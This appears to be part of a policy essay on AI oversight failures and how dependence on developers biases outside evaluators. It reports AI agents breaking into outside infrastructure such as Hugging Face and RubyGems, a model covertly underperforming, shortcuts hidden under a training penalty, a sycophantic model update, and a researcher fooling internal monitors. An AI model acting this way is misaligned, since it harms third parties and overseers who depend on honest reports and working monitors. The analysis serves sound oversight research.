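The oldest case is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), results from automated tests and a trial with a small share of users looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the release process included no specific test for sycophancy.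 OpenAI released the update anyway, which it later called the wrong decision. It recognised the problem within two days of the release and began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

Testing the update on more users would not have helped much, because people who enjoy flattery tend to approve of a flattering model. The testers were the only layer that noticed anything before release, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable metrics. The testers needed a veto, which could mean the right to delay a launch for a few days while someone designs a test for their concerns. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over such concerns even when the metrics look good.

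### How far these cases can be generalised

A single well-documented failure can prove that a weakness exists. Recent failures show that an alert may not lead to action, that a contractor may not have closed its internet connection, and that a model's reasoning may not give a monitor an honest account of the model's situation. A developer can check its own oversight chain for each of these weaknesses without knowing how common they are.

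The cases can't show how often oversight fails, because developers rarely publish the failures they catch. Suppose two developers each run the agent from the running example and have 120 serious failures a year. One chain catches 110 of them and the other catches ten. If outsiders discover five missed failures at each company, both public records will consist of five missed failures, even though one chain caught 11 times as many as the other.

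Failures that nobody found or disclosed are missing too. Much of the 2026 list was found because somebody looked. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic's search, and preparing transcripts for METR exposed the fourth incident. Willison also records that outside researchers reported in September that OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a public software library, in May. OpenAI had not disclosed the attack. A developer with no reported incidents may have better oversight than Anthropic, or it may have searched less.

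The cases also overlap, because four developers used the same contractor, Irregular. Their incidents are closer to one piece of evidence about contractors than to four. Most of the break-ins happened without the safeguards that customers' agents have. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its production software and instructions could cut the models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure to less than 1% of its level in the test set-up. The break-ins are therefore weak evidence of how often a customer's agent would do the same. But a company that loses warnings between teams could also lose them in a customer deployment.

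The table sets out how each layer performed.

| Case | Barriers and safeguards | Automated monitoring | People inside | People outside | Time until the organisation knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | Network controls failed | Two alerts before the break-in, none about the break-in itself | Saw signs but let testing continue or resume | Hugging Face detected it | Nine days after the break-in, eight weeks after the first signs |
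| Anthropic's four incidents | Internet connection open by mistake | No live monitoring | Found them by searching old records | PyPI removed one harmful package, and two affected organisations noticed nothing | About three months for the earliest of the first three, at least six for the fourth |
| Meta | Internet connection open by mistake | Unclear | Confirmed the incident | The Information reported it | Unclear |
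| Google's break-ins | Tests run by the same contractor | Unclear | Knew in July, kept it private until September | The Wall Street Journal asked | About two months |
| UK AI Security Institute | Internet access on purpose, filters off | Unclear | Counted 19 instances | An outsider warned about the malicious code | Published a week after the tests |
| GPT-6 Astra's covert underperformance | None aimed at this failure | Mostly missed it | Staff noticed, then ran a comparison | No known role | Unclear |
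| Google's training penalty | The penalty itself caused the problem | Openly discussed shortcuts fell, which looked like progress | Google found the error | No known role | Unclear |
| GPT-4o update | No release test for sycophancy | Favourable metrics | Testers felt uneasy, but the metrics outweighed them | Trial users liked the update | Two days after release |

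## How dependence on the developer biases evaluators

Capture happens when an evaluator comes to serve the interests of the company it is judging. Irregular tested models for the developers that hired it, and METR could investigate the Hugging Face break-in because OpenAI gave it access. Each arrangement gave the evaluator something to lose by displeasing the company it was judging, though neither proves that anyone softened a finding.

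Even without a bribe, a captured evaluator may agree to a narrower scope, accept a convenient explanation for an odd result, or drop a criticism that would start an argument. It can do this while running sound tests and publishing only true statements.

### Where the pressure comes from

Fees are the most familiar way that dependence on a developer can bias an evaluator. Apollo Research, which evaluates advanced AI models, generally charges the companies it works for market rates. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that it refuses pay that depends on the outcome, takes no other grants or investments from those companies, and removes staff from an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the company. These rules stop a developer from buying a particular verdict, but the evaluator still has an incentive to keep the developer as a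 client.

An evaluator that charges nothing still needs the model, the logs and somebody to explain them, and the developer decides how much of each to provide. The developer may also control what the evaluator can publish, partly through the evaluator's own rules. In February 2026, METR described a confidentiality policy that limits staff to public information when they comment on AI developers outside official communications. Developers would share less without such rules, but the rules leave the people who know most about a developer's weaknesses among the least free to mention them.

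The prospect of a job with the developer can also bias evaluators. AEF-1 is a standard for independent evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that the standard's checklist covers only jobs that staff hold with the developer or a direct competitor during the evaluation. Staff would not have to disclose that they left the developer last month or have a job offer from it. The scientific journal PNAS asks its authors about the previous four years.

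When METR assessed Anthropic in autumn 2026, one member of its team had been in talks with Anthropic about a role, yet the checklist answer was still "No". METR disclosed the talks even though the checklist did not require it to. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the person declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

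Ties to a rival can bias an evaluator against the developer. AEF-1 bars the developer under test from controlling the evaluator, but Bak-Coleman notes that it doesn't expressly bar a competitor from doing so. OpenAI announced Goodfire as an embedded assessor in November 2026, and Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If Anthropic still holds the stake, though, the financial incentive would favour a harsh report on OpenAI.

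Bias from a shared outlook is harder to regulate, because it can arise even when evaluators and developers want nothing from each other. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces how the same wealthy donors invest in AI companies and fund charities, how those charities fund evaluators, and how staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. Much of the money comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to where they do the most good and treats AI risk as one of its main causes. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the top AI companies.

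People with a common background may agree on which risks deserve attention and miss the same problems. In the running example, an evaluator and a developer who both worry mainly about AI escaping human control might both pay too little attention to deleted backups. This correlated failure can occur even if both are honest. A shared outlook does not always favour the developer, since it can also make an evaluator more alarmed about a risk than an outsider would be.

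The last channel is evaluators' need to be invited back. It strengthens the others, because a developer that can refuse the next contract or login can influence evaluators without threatening them. In the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories ask developers to protect evaluators from retaliation for unflattering conclusions, and call for funding that would continue after such conclusions.

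### What an honest report costs

A simple model shows how strong this pressure can be. Let V be the value of future work for the developer, and d the drop in the evaluator's chance of getting that work if it publishes an adverse report. Let e be the chance that somebody exposes a false clearance, and L the penalty if they do. An evaluator that cares only about money will clear a dangerous system whenever

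e × L < d × V

Suppose an outside evaluator finds that the oversight chain in the running example is much worse than the developer believes. Future work for the developer is worth $5 million, and an adverse report would cut the chance of renewal from 90% to 60%. Reporting honestly therefore costs the evaluator an expected $1.5 million (30% of $5 million). If a false clearance has a 5% chance of exposure, the penalty must exceed $30 million to outweigh that loss, six times the value of the future work. A small evaluator may not have $30 million to lose, and raising the penalty beyond the amount that would bankrupt it adds no deterrence.

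An exposure rate of 5% isn't unusually low. It would result from a 25% chance that the weakness caused a failure outsiders noticed and a 20% chance that investigators then traced the problem to the evaluator's report. A penalty of $3 million would be enough if exposure were ten times as likely, but it would have to exceed $300 million if exposure were a tenth as likely. Concern for reputation disciplines evaluators best when bad work soon becomes obvious, so it is weakest for the rare failures that this kind of oversight is meant to catch.

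Deterrence is harder when the evaluator is unsure whether the system is dangerous. If it thinks there is only a 20% chance that the system is dangerous, its chance of exposure after clearing the system drops from 5% to 1%, and the required penalty rises to $150 million. A lenient reading of ambiguous evidence therefore carries a smaller expected penalty than a lie, and the evaluator may not notice that it is being lenient.

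Real evaluators care about more than money, and an adverse report can win them work from customers or regulators who value candour. Some developers want to hear bad news early. The model leaves out these factors, so it can't predict what a particular evaluator will do. It does apply to an evaluator that charges no fee, in which case V is the value of access to the developer's next AI model.

### Publishing only the favourable report

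Hiring several evaluators should help, but only if the developer can't choose which of their reports to publish. Suppose each evaluator has a 20% chance of clearing a dangerous system, independently of the others. A developer that can publish one favourable report and withhold the rest needs only one evaluator to make that mistake.

| Evaluators hired | At least one clears the dangerous system | All of them clear it |
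|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 4% |
| 3 | 49% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 67% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 89% | practically never |

With three evaluators, the developer has a 49% chance of obtaining at least one favourable report on a dangerous system. If all three reports had to be published, the chance that all three would clear the system would be 0.8%, even with equally good evaluators.

When the developer chooses which report to publish, customers lose information even if the system is safe. Suppose a customer initially thinks a system is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and that each evaluator independently clears a safe system 90% of the time and a dangerous one 20% of the time. If there were one evaluator, whose report would be published whatever it found, a clearance would raise the customer's estimate that the system is safe to 82%. If the developer instead picked one clearance to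 publish from three reports, the estimate would rise to only 67%. If all three reports were published and all cleared the system, it would rise to 99%.

A panel of independent evaluators catches more failures, but its verdicts also vary more, which gives the developer a better chance of finding an evaluator that will clear a faulty system. If three evaluators each wrongly clear such a system 20% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one clears it is 49%, and the chance that all three do is 0.8%. If half of each evaluator's false clearances came from causes that affected all three, the first chance would fall to 37% and the second would rise to about 10%.

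A developer can get this effect without suppressing a finished report, by ending an evaluation that is going badly or by hiring whichever firm has been most lenient with its competitors. METR gave the four participants in its 2026 pilot a right to leave without anyone knowing, which would allow the same selection. There is no sign that a company used this right, but the right was designed to keep any exit hidden.

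### Evidence from bonds, medicine and aircraft

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Investors paid for the ratings until the agencies began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Moody's made the change in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) in 1974, so for a few years Moody's charged issuers while S&P did not.

Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of about 800 corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's charged issuers throughout this period. While S&P still charged investors, its ratings were lower than Moody's ratings of the same bonds. After S&P began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. They rose only for bonds where S&P had most to gain from pleasing the issuer, because the expected fee was high or the credit quality was low.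 A general change in S&P's methods would not easily explain that pattern. The comparison does not show whether S&P had become too generous or had previously been too strict.

In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) studied the growth of a third agency, Fitch, which roughly tripled its share of ratings in the decade after 1997. Where Fitch grew more, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and those ratings became worse at predicting which companies would default. Adding an evaluator had apparently given issuers more choice without giving investors better information. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) contested this finding in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* They argued that Fitch had grown in industries that already differed from the rest, and found no effect of competition once they allowed for this.

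Medicine has the largest body of evidence. The Cochrane review *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) combined studies of drug and device research and found that research sponsored by manufacturers reached favourable conclusions about 34% more often than research with other funding. The usual checks on study quality did not explain the gap, so a reader who relied on them would probably have missed the bias. Manufacturers may also choose to test the products most likely to succeed, which would produce part of the gap without biasing anyone.

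In aircraft certification, the pressure on evaluators came from their employer. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some of a manufacturer's employees approve parts of a design on its behalf while the manufacturer continues to pay them. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated this arrangement. Its 2020 final report cites Boeing's 2016 survey of these employees, in which 39% perceived potential undue pressure and 29% worried about what would happen to them if they reported it. One of these employees knew that Boeing was delivering aircraft on which a sensor warning didn't work, but did not inform the FAA.

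The survey measured what people felt, so it can't show how many approvals the pressure changed. The drug and ratings studies compare outcomes but didn't randomly assign sponsors or fees. A field experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, described in the next section, did vary who chose and paid the auditor.

### METR's money and terms

Besides refusing payment from AI companies, METR no longer accepts donations from employees of frontier AI companies (those building the most advanced models). In an earlier fundraising post, METR said it was open to such donations if they made up less than half of its funding and none came from senior decision-makers. It also described itself as "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" and gave free model access as an example. Several developers provided access for METR's ordinary research even when it wasn't evaluating them.

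Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that accepting free tokens undermines an evaluator's refusal of fees, since tokens are the main product that developers sell. These credits can be substantial, as when OpenAI supplied $400,000 worth for the Hugging Face investigation. Credits used up in testing a developer's models don't enrich the evaluator as a fee would. But if the evaluator also relies on free tokens for its other research, offending a developer could put that research at risk as well as the assessment.

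Gyges also points to a $10 million grant that METR received through a programme at RAND, a research organisation. The programme's money came from Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that the grant-maker always meant the money for METR, but concedes there is no proof. Even if so, the donors are two steps away from the developer, and their influence would be much harder to establish than a client's.

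METR's account of its *Frontier Risk Report* gives more detail on how the need for good relations with the companies affected the work. The companies had no veto, but they could withdraw silently and redact material. METR mentioned a redaction in the report only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, which it called a subjective judgement. Some interesting supporting details were therefore removed without a note. METR also set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, and in some cases left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment.

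Any careful author would leave out a claim like that. Omitting it would be biased if flattering claims of the same quality stayed in, and it is unclear from METR's account whether they did. METR stands by its conclusions but says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

The terms had improved by the time METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on them. METR used that right to report that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. The reason is plausible, but outsiders still can't check the central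 estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic also narrowed the scope midway through the assessment. It dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion on the question. METR noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

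### Contractors, non-profits and government institutes

Each way of funding an evaluator closes some channels and leaves others open.

| | Paid contractor | Non-profit such as METR | Government institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Fees from developers | Donations, plus free tokens | Taxes |
| Access | Set by a contract | Mostly at the developer's discretion | Mostly at the developer's discretion |
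| What a harsh report may cost | The next contract | The next invitation | The next invitation, and perhaps political support |
| Where staff may work next | Developers, among others | Developers, among others | Developers, among others |

A publicly funded evaluator doesn't need a fee from the developer, but it still depends on the developer for access. Anthropic, for example, declined to let the UK AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. A government institute also answers to ministers, who may want AI companies to invest in their country. A paid contractor can have more secure access, because it can write that access into an agreement that a court would enforce.

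Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defines an independent evaluator as one that holds no equity in the company and does not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic works with METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Six METR employees now have access much like that of Anthropic's own staff, and Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the company can't veto their conclusions. Anthropic provides their equipment and workspace and can still require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). It is hard to see how evaluators could work inside a company without depending on it operationally to some extent.

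### What closeness buys

Defenders of these arrangements reply that a distant evaluator would see very little. For example, in the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, which Brinsa (2026) describes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR, which could read the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Nobody outside the company could have made that comparison from the public text.

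Access also allows more demanding tests. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how the researcher who attacked Anthropic's internal monitoring played the part of a misbehaving AI model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could also have read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. A current model would therefore struggle to do the same, because the monitors can read its reasoning.

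Skilled evaluators are also scarce because the AI research community is small. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that people from the leading developers are well suited to evaluating models, and METR says it has to compete with those companies for staff. Excluding everyone who used to work at a developer or has a friend at one would leave few people able to do the work.

Suppose the oversight chain in the running example has 20 weaknesses. A distant evaluator finds two and publishes both. An embedded evaluator finds 12 but publishes only nine, leaving out three to avoid conflict with the developer. The public learns much more from the embedded evaluator, even though it is biased. The comparison changes if the three it leaves out are the most serious, or if customers take the report as proof that nothing else is wrong.

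That second danger depends partly on how people describe the arrangement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the supervisors that regulators place inside banks as a precedent. Gyges rejects the comparison because Anthropic can remove its evaluators, whereas a bank can't remove its supervisors. Gyges also doubts that an organisation of about 35 people could keep track of a company that employs thousands. METR wrote in an older post that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. It has since done much more ambitious assessments, but its reports still serve better as expert evidence than as a certificate of safety.

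### Direct evidence from AI evaluation

No published study seems to compare the verdicts of paid, unpaid and government evaluators on the same AI system, so nobody knows how large the bias is. The most direct evidence is METR's admission about its pilot, and an evaluator would have little reason to invent such an admission. However, it concerns omissions and procedure, and METR does not believe that these problems changed the conclusions.

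Some published findings are evidence against complete capture. In its November 2026 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published this while its staff had privileged access to Anthropic and good reason to want to keep it. Such disagreements show that an evaluator can criticise its host in public, but not how many criticisms it withheld or whether a less dependent evaluator would have called the risk low.

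Drafts of evaluators' reports would be better evidence of bias, because comparing them with the final versions shows what changed after the developer responded. METR (2026) published both the original and updated versions of its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, with an appendix on the differences. Readers can judge whether each change corrected a mistake or softened a criticism.

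## Appointing, paying and inspecting evaluators

The best experiment on making evaluators independent of the companies they judge took place in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each plant has hired and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this arrangement for a random half of 473 plants over two years (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

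### The Gujarat experiment

Plants in the new scheme faced four changes:

1. The researchers drew each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the result.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the average cost of a proper audit. Plants under the old rules paid about 24,000 rupees, which for most of them was less than the required measurements cost.
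3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old rules, many auditors were inventing numbers. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (solid matter in smoke), but 59% exceeded it in the repeat measurements. Across all pollutants, the auditors' readings fell within the limits 29 percentage points more often than the repeat readings did. The new scheme cut that gap by 23 points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more pollution at plants in the new scheme, so the improvement can't have come only from attracting more honest firms.

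About six months after the last audits, plants in the new scheme also polluted less than those under the old rules, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The reduction was mostly in water pollution and came from the plants furthest over the limits, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limits barely rose. A few very dirty plants under the old rules also inflate the average effect, which shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations when the most extreme 1% of readings are capped.

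Nobody can say how much each of the four changes contributed, because Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test them separately and the changes depend on one another. For example, a central pool does little good if the plant can still choose a lenient auditor, and drawing auditors at random won't help much if the fee is too low to pay for measurements. Two findings hint at the effects of individual changes. Reported pollution in the new scheme jumped at the start of the second year, exactly when pay for accuracy began. Firms whose work the colleges had recently rechecked also became more accurate at plants under the old rules. But the researchers randomised neither the pay for accuracy nor the rechecks, so other causes are possible.

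### What differs for AI

No instrument measures how dangerous an AI agent is, and two honest evaluators can read the same evidence and disagree about the risk. A laboratory, by contrast, can check another's measurement by sampling the same pipe with the same kind of instrument. Paying AI evaluators to agree with each other would encourage them to give the conventional answer and reward those who share a blind spot.

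Some parts of an evaluation are easier to repeat. Suppose an evaluator reports that the oversight chain in the running example catches 90% of planted failures, and a second evaluator plants 60 fresh ones of the same kinds in a saved copy of the system. If the true rate is 60%, the chain will catch about 36 instead of the expected 54, which shows that the first report was badly wrong. If the true rate is 85%, it will catch about 51, but a chain that really catches 90% would catch 51 or fewer about one time in seven. Repeat checks are therefore better at deterring evaluators from inventing results than from being mildly optimistic. The second evaluator needs a saved copy because the developer may have changed its monitors since the first evaluation.

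Another option is to plant a known fault. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012), in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the person paid to watch it reports the change. An inspector could disable part of the logging in a copy of the agent's system and give that copy to the evaluator. If the report doesn't mention the gap, the evaluator either missed it or left it out. This works only for faults the inspector has thought of, but it lets the inspector check the evaluator's report against a known fact, much as the second pollution reading did.

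Truthful reports are also of little use unless someone acts on them. In the year before the experiment, the Gujarat regulator cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of the plants. If nobody can impose a comparable penalty on an AI developer, better reports may change its behaviour much less.

### Who appoints and who pays

If someone other than the developer appoints the evaluator, the developer can't choose a lenient one. Suppose five firms are qualified to assess the agent in the running example, and three of them would report that its monitors are weak. A developer that knows this can hire one of the other two. A random draw has a 60% chance of picking a firm that would report the weakness. If the developer may first reject one firm, and rejects one of those three, the chance falls to 50%.

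In the previous section's model, an adverse report cost the evaluator an expected $1.5 million in lost future work. Assigning the next job by random draw, regardless of what the last report concluded, would remove that cost. Repeat checks instead raise the expected penalty for a false clearance. If a second evaluator repeats one evaluation in five and always exposes a false clearance, the penalty needed to offset the lost work falls from $30 million to $7.5 million.

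Random selection needs a reasonably large pool of evaluators. In the experiment's first year, 42 audit firms were working in the sample. Only a handful of organisations can assess an advanced AI model, and many of them have worked for its developer or a rival. Random selection could also pick a firm that knows biosecurity but not computer security. A regulator that chooses directly can match skills better, but its political interests may influence the choice. Whoever chooses should exclude any firm that helped to design the controls under review, a conflict of interest that Desai also warns about.

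Changing who pays is less effective by itself. In 2008, New York's attorney general got credit rating agencies to agree to upfront payment, which stops an issuer from withholding the fee after seeing the rating. But the issuer can still take its next bond to another agency. A levy on all developers, paid into a common fund, ends the evaluator's financial dependence on the developer it evaluates if the fund's managers also choose the evaluator. The managers then have to set the fee. If it is too low, evaluators may invent results, as in Gujarat, and if it is flat, they may stop early on difficult systems. Funding evaluators through taxes avoids the levy but exposes them to budget cuts. Insurers could also pay for evaluations, and they have a reason to want accurate reports because they would pay for the failures.

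Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, although it said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better.

### Terms, access and publication

Rotation limits how long an evaluator can depend on one client. Gujarat already barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. This hadn't stopped the false reports, because a reputation for leniency helped a firm win its next client. Rotation also discards what an evaluator has learned, which is a serious loss when it has spent months learning how a developer's monitors work. A fixed term that the developer can't end early protects an evaluator from dismissal over bad news. The two can be combined in a single three-year appointment, with no renewal and no dismissal except for misconduct.

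Guaranteed access prevents a developer from punishing an evaluator by withholding future access, provided that the contract specifies what the guarantee covers. It also creates a security risk, because everyone with access to a model's internal workings could leak or lose them.

A right to publish matters most when the developer can choose which of several reports to release. One remedy is to register each evaluation with an outside body before it begins and require a published conclusion by a set date. If a developer ended an evaluation early, the missing conclusion would be visible in the register. The evaluator should also state how much the developer removed from the report. Technical details that would help attackers can wait until the developer has fixed the fault.

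### Liability and legal protection

Liability for careless reports makes false clearances more expensive for evaluators, but it also encourages them to avoid difficult questions and fill their reports with qualifications. A small evaluator can't pay a large claim, so liability works better with compulsory insurance. Insurers can also charge careless firms more or refuse to cover them.

Evaluators also need protection from the developers whose models they test. Breaking a model's safeguards may violate its terms of use, and a developer that dislikes the findings could sue or close the evaluator's account. A safe harbour is a promise, in law or in a contract, that nobody will punish testing done in good faith. If it is too broad, it also protects an evaluator that carelessly damages a system.

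### Inspecting the evaluators

The American energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding large debts. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million for auditing the company and slightly more for consulting. Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private non-profit body that decides which firms may audit listed companies, inspects their work and fines them.

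Under the reform, a committee of independent directors now hires the auditor, but the company still pays. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, had asked Congress to require companies to change auditors periodically, but it did not. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of outside auditors.

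Inspectors can become too close to the firms they inspect. In 2019, the audit firm KPMG paid a $50 million penalty after some of its partners obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. The lists came from PCAOB staff, some of whom had moved to KPMG, and the firm used the lists to revise its paperwork before the inspectors arrived. An inspector of AI evaluators would have to keep its planted faults secret and restrict staff moves between inspecting and evaluating.

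Such an inspector could compare an evaluator's drafts with its final reports, rerun some of its tests and check whether the reported scope matched the work. Inspection costs money and takes skilled people away from evaluation, but it can reveal findings that an evaluator made and then left out, which a repeat check can't.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) combines many of these remedies in a proposal to audit the developers of the most capable models. The auditors would be private firms and non-profits with access to confidential material, including model internals, the allocation of computing power and interviews with staff. They would examine the whole company as well as individual models, because a model can do harm before any customer uses it. They would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social effects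 such as addiction to AI.

The proposal grades each audit by how much confidence its conclusions deserve. It calls the grades AI Assurance Levels, or AALs.

| Level | How the auditor works | What a reader can conclude | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on what the company provides, and mainly examines a particular system | The system has the reported properties, if the company's information is right | The best of current practice, proposed as a baseline for all frontier AI |
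| AAL-2 | Sees more confidential material, relies less on the company's statements and considers company-wide risks | The company's wider practices support its claims, unless it has deceived the auditor | Proposed as a near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes still less for granted across the company's systems, processes and risks | Deception would be difficult, but remains possible | Not yet feasible |
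| AAL-4 | Can detect any deception large enough to matter | The company has not misled the auditor on anything important | Not yet feasible |

In the running example, an AAL-1 auditor might confirm that the monitor catches 80% of planted failures in the version and logs the developer supplied. An AAL-2 auditor would also check whether the company runs that version and what managers do with the flags. It would take an AAL-4 audit to rule out the possibility that the developer had prepared a special version for the auditors.

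A high assurance level doesn't mean that a system is safe, since an AAL-2 audit could establish with little doubt that the system is dangerous. The levels also differ from Ghanem and Al-Bander's independence grades, which concern the evaluator's owner, components and evidence. An auditor with excellent access may still depend on the developer for its next contract, so a customer needs to know both the assurance level and the auditor's terms of appointment.

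To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues want them to disclose financial ties and work on standard terms, so that developers can't shop for favourable ones. They also want a waiting period for people who move between auditing and the industry. They consider alternatives to payment by the audited company urgent, but their scheme doesn't require one. They propose that a non-profit modelled on the PCAOB inspect auditors, with the power to withdraw their accreditation. The government would have the final say over the non-profit's standards.

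Under this proposal, each finding would state the conditions it depends on and lapse when one of them changed. If the developer in the example replaced its monitor in April, the catch rate that an auditor confirmed in March would no longer count. Automatic checks would test for such changes between full audits. This would fix a serious weakness of annual certificates, which can stay valid after such a change, but the developer would have to disclose every relevant change or let the auditor's software detect it.

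Several of the paper's many authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that assess AI and would gain work from the plan. That is a reason to examine the argument closely, especially the claim that private auditors would be better placed than governments to do most of the job.

### The rules in December 2026

Most of the rules in force leave the choice of evaluator to the developer.

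| Measure | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Who can overrule the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord (voluntary) | The company | The company | The company's management and board |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | The developer | The developer | The developer, subject to the European Commission |
| EU AI Act, the Commission's own evaluations | The Commission | The Commission | The Commission, subject to the EU courts |
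| California's law | The developer, if it uses one | The developer | The developer |
| New York's law | The developer, if it uses one | The developer | The developer, under the eye of a state office |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | The US Department of Energy | Taxpayers | The department |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Unclear | Unclear | A court, if the government wants to block a model |
| Amodei's November plan | Unclear | Unclear | The government, which could block risky training |

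According to Stan, the White House Accord gives the six companies until 31 December to hire auditors, form an internal safety team and announce a roadmap for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027. The auditors will therefore start work before the companies have to settle the standards for the controls under review. The companies also aim to have a board committee meet by the end of January to review compliance.

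The board committee is the accord's main protection for auditors who report problems, since it is supposed to make sure that the company fixes them, but it is still part of the company. Mascellino reports that President Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). If that board could choose the auditors or read their full reports, the auditors would be much more independent under the accord.

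The early access to models that Trump requested for the government in June is a separate arrangement. Its purpose, according to the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI*, is to find cybersecurity threats before release. Officials choose and pay the testers, but developers can decline to take part, and the tests end before the 10 million monthly tasks begin.

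The EU has the strongest powers now in force. Developers that sign its code of practice agree to have qualified outside evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is much like one already shown to be safe or the developer searches and finds nobody suitable. They also promise not to retaliate against outsiders who test in good faith. Each developer picks its own evaluators, but under the AI Act the European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine a developer that refuses access. The Commission's power to appoint experts is the nearest existing equivalent to outside appointment in the Gujarat scheme, though it is meant for use when needed, not for routine checks of every model.

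California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they use outside evaluators but does not require them to use any. The act protects certain employees who report serious dangers, but not outside evaluators. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar and sets up an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

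Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would bar developers from releasing an advanced system unless they had taken part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which The Next Web described in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). That draft would not require evaluators to have a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. A test result that raised serious but uncertain concerns would probably not be enough. Any bill that hasn't passed when the present Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

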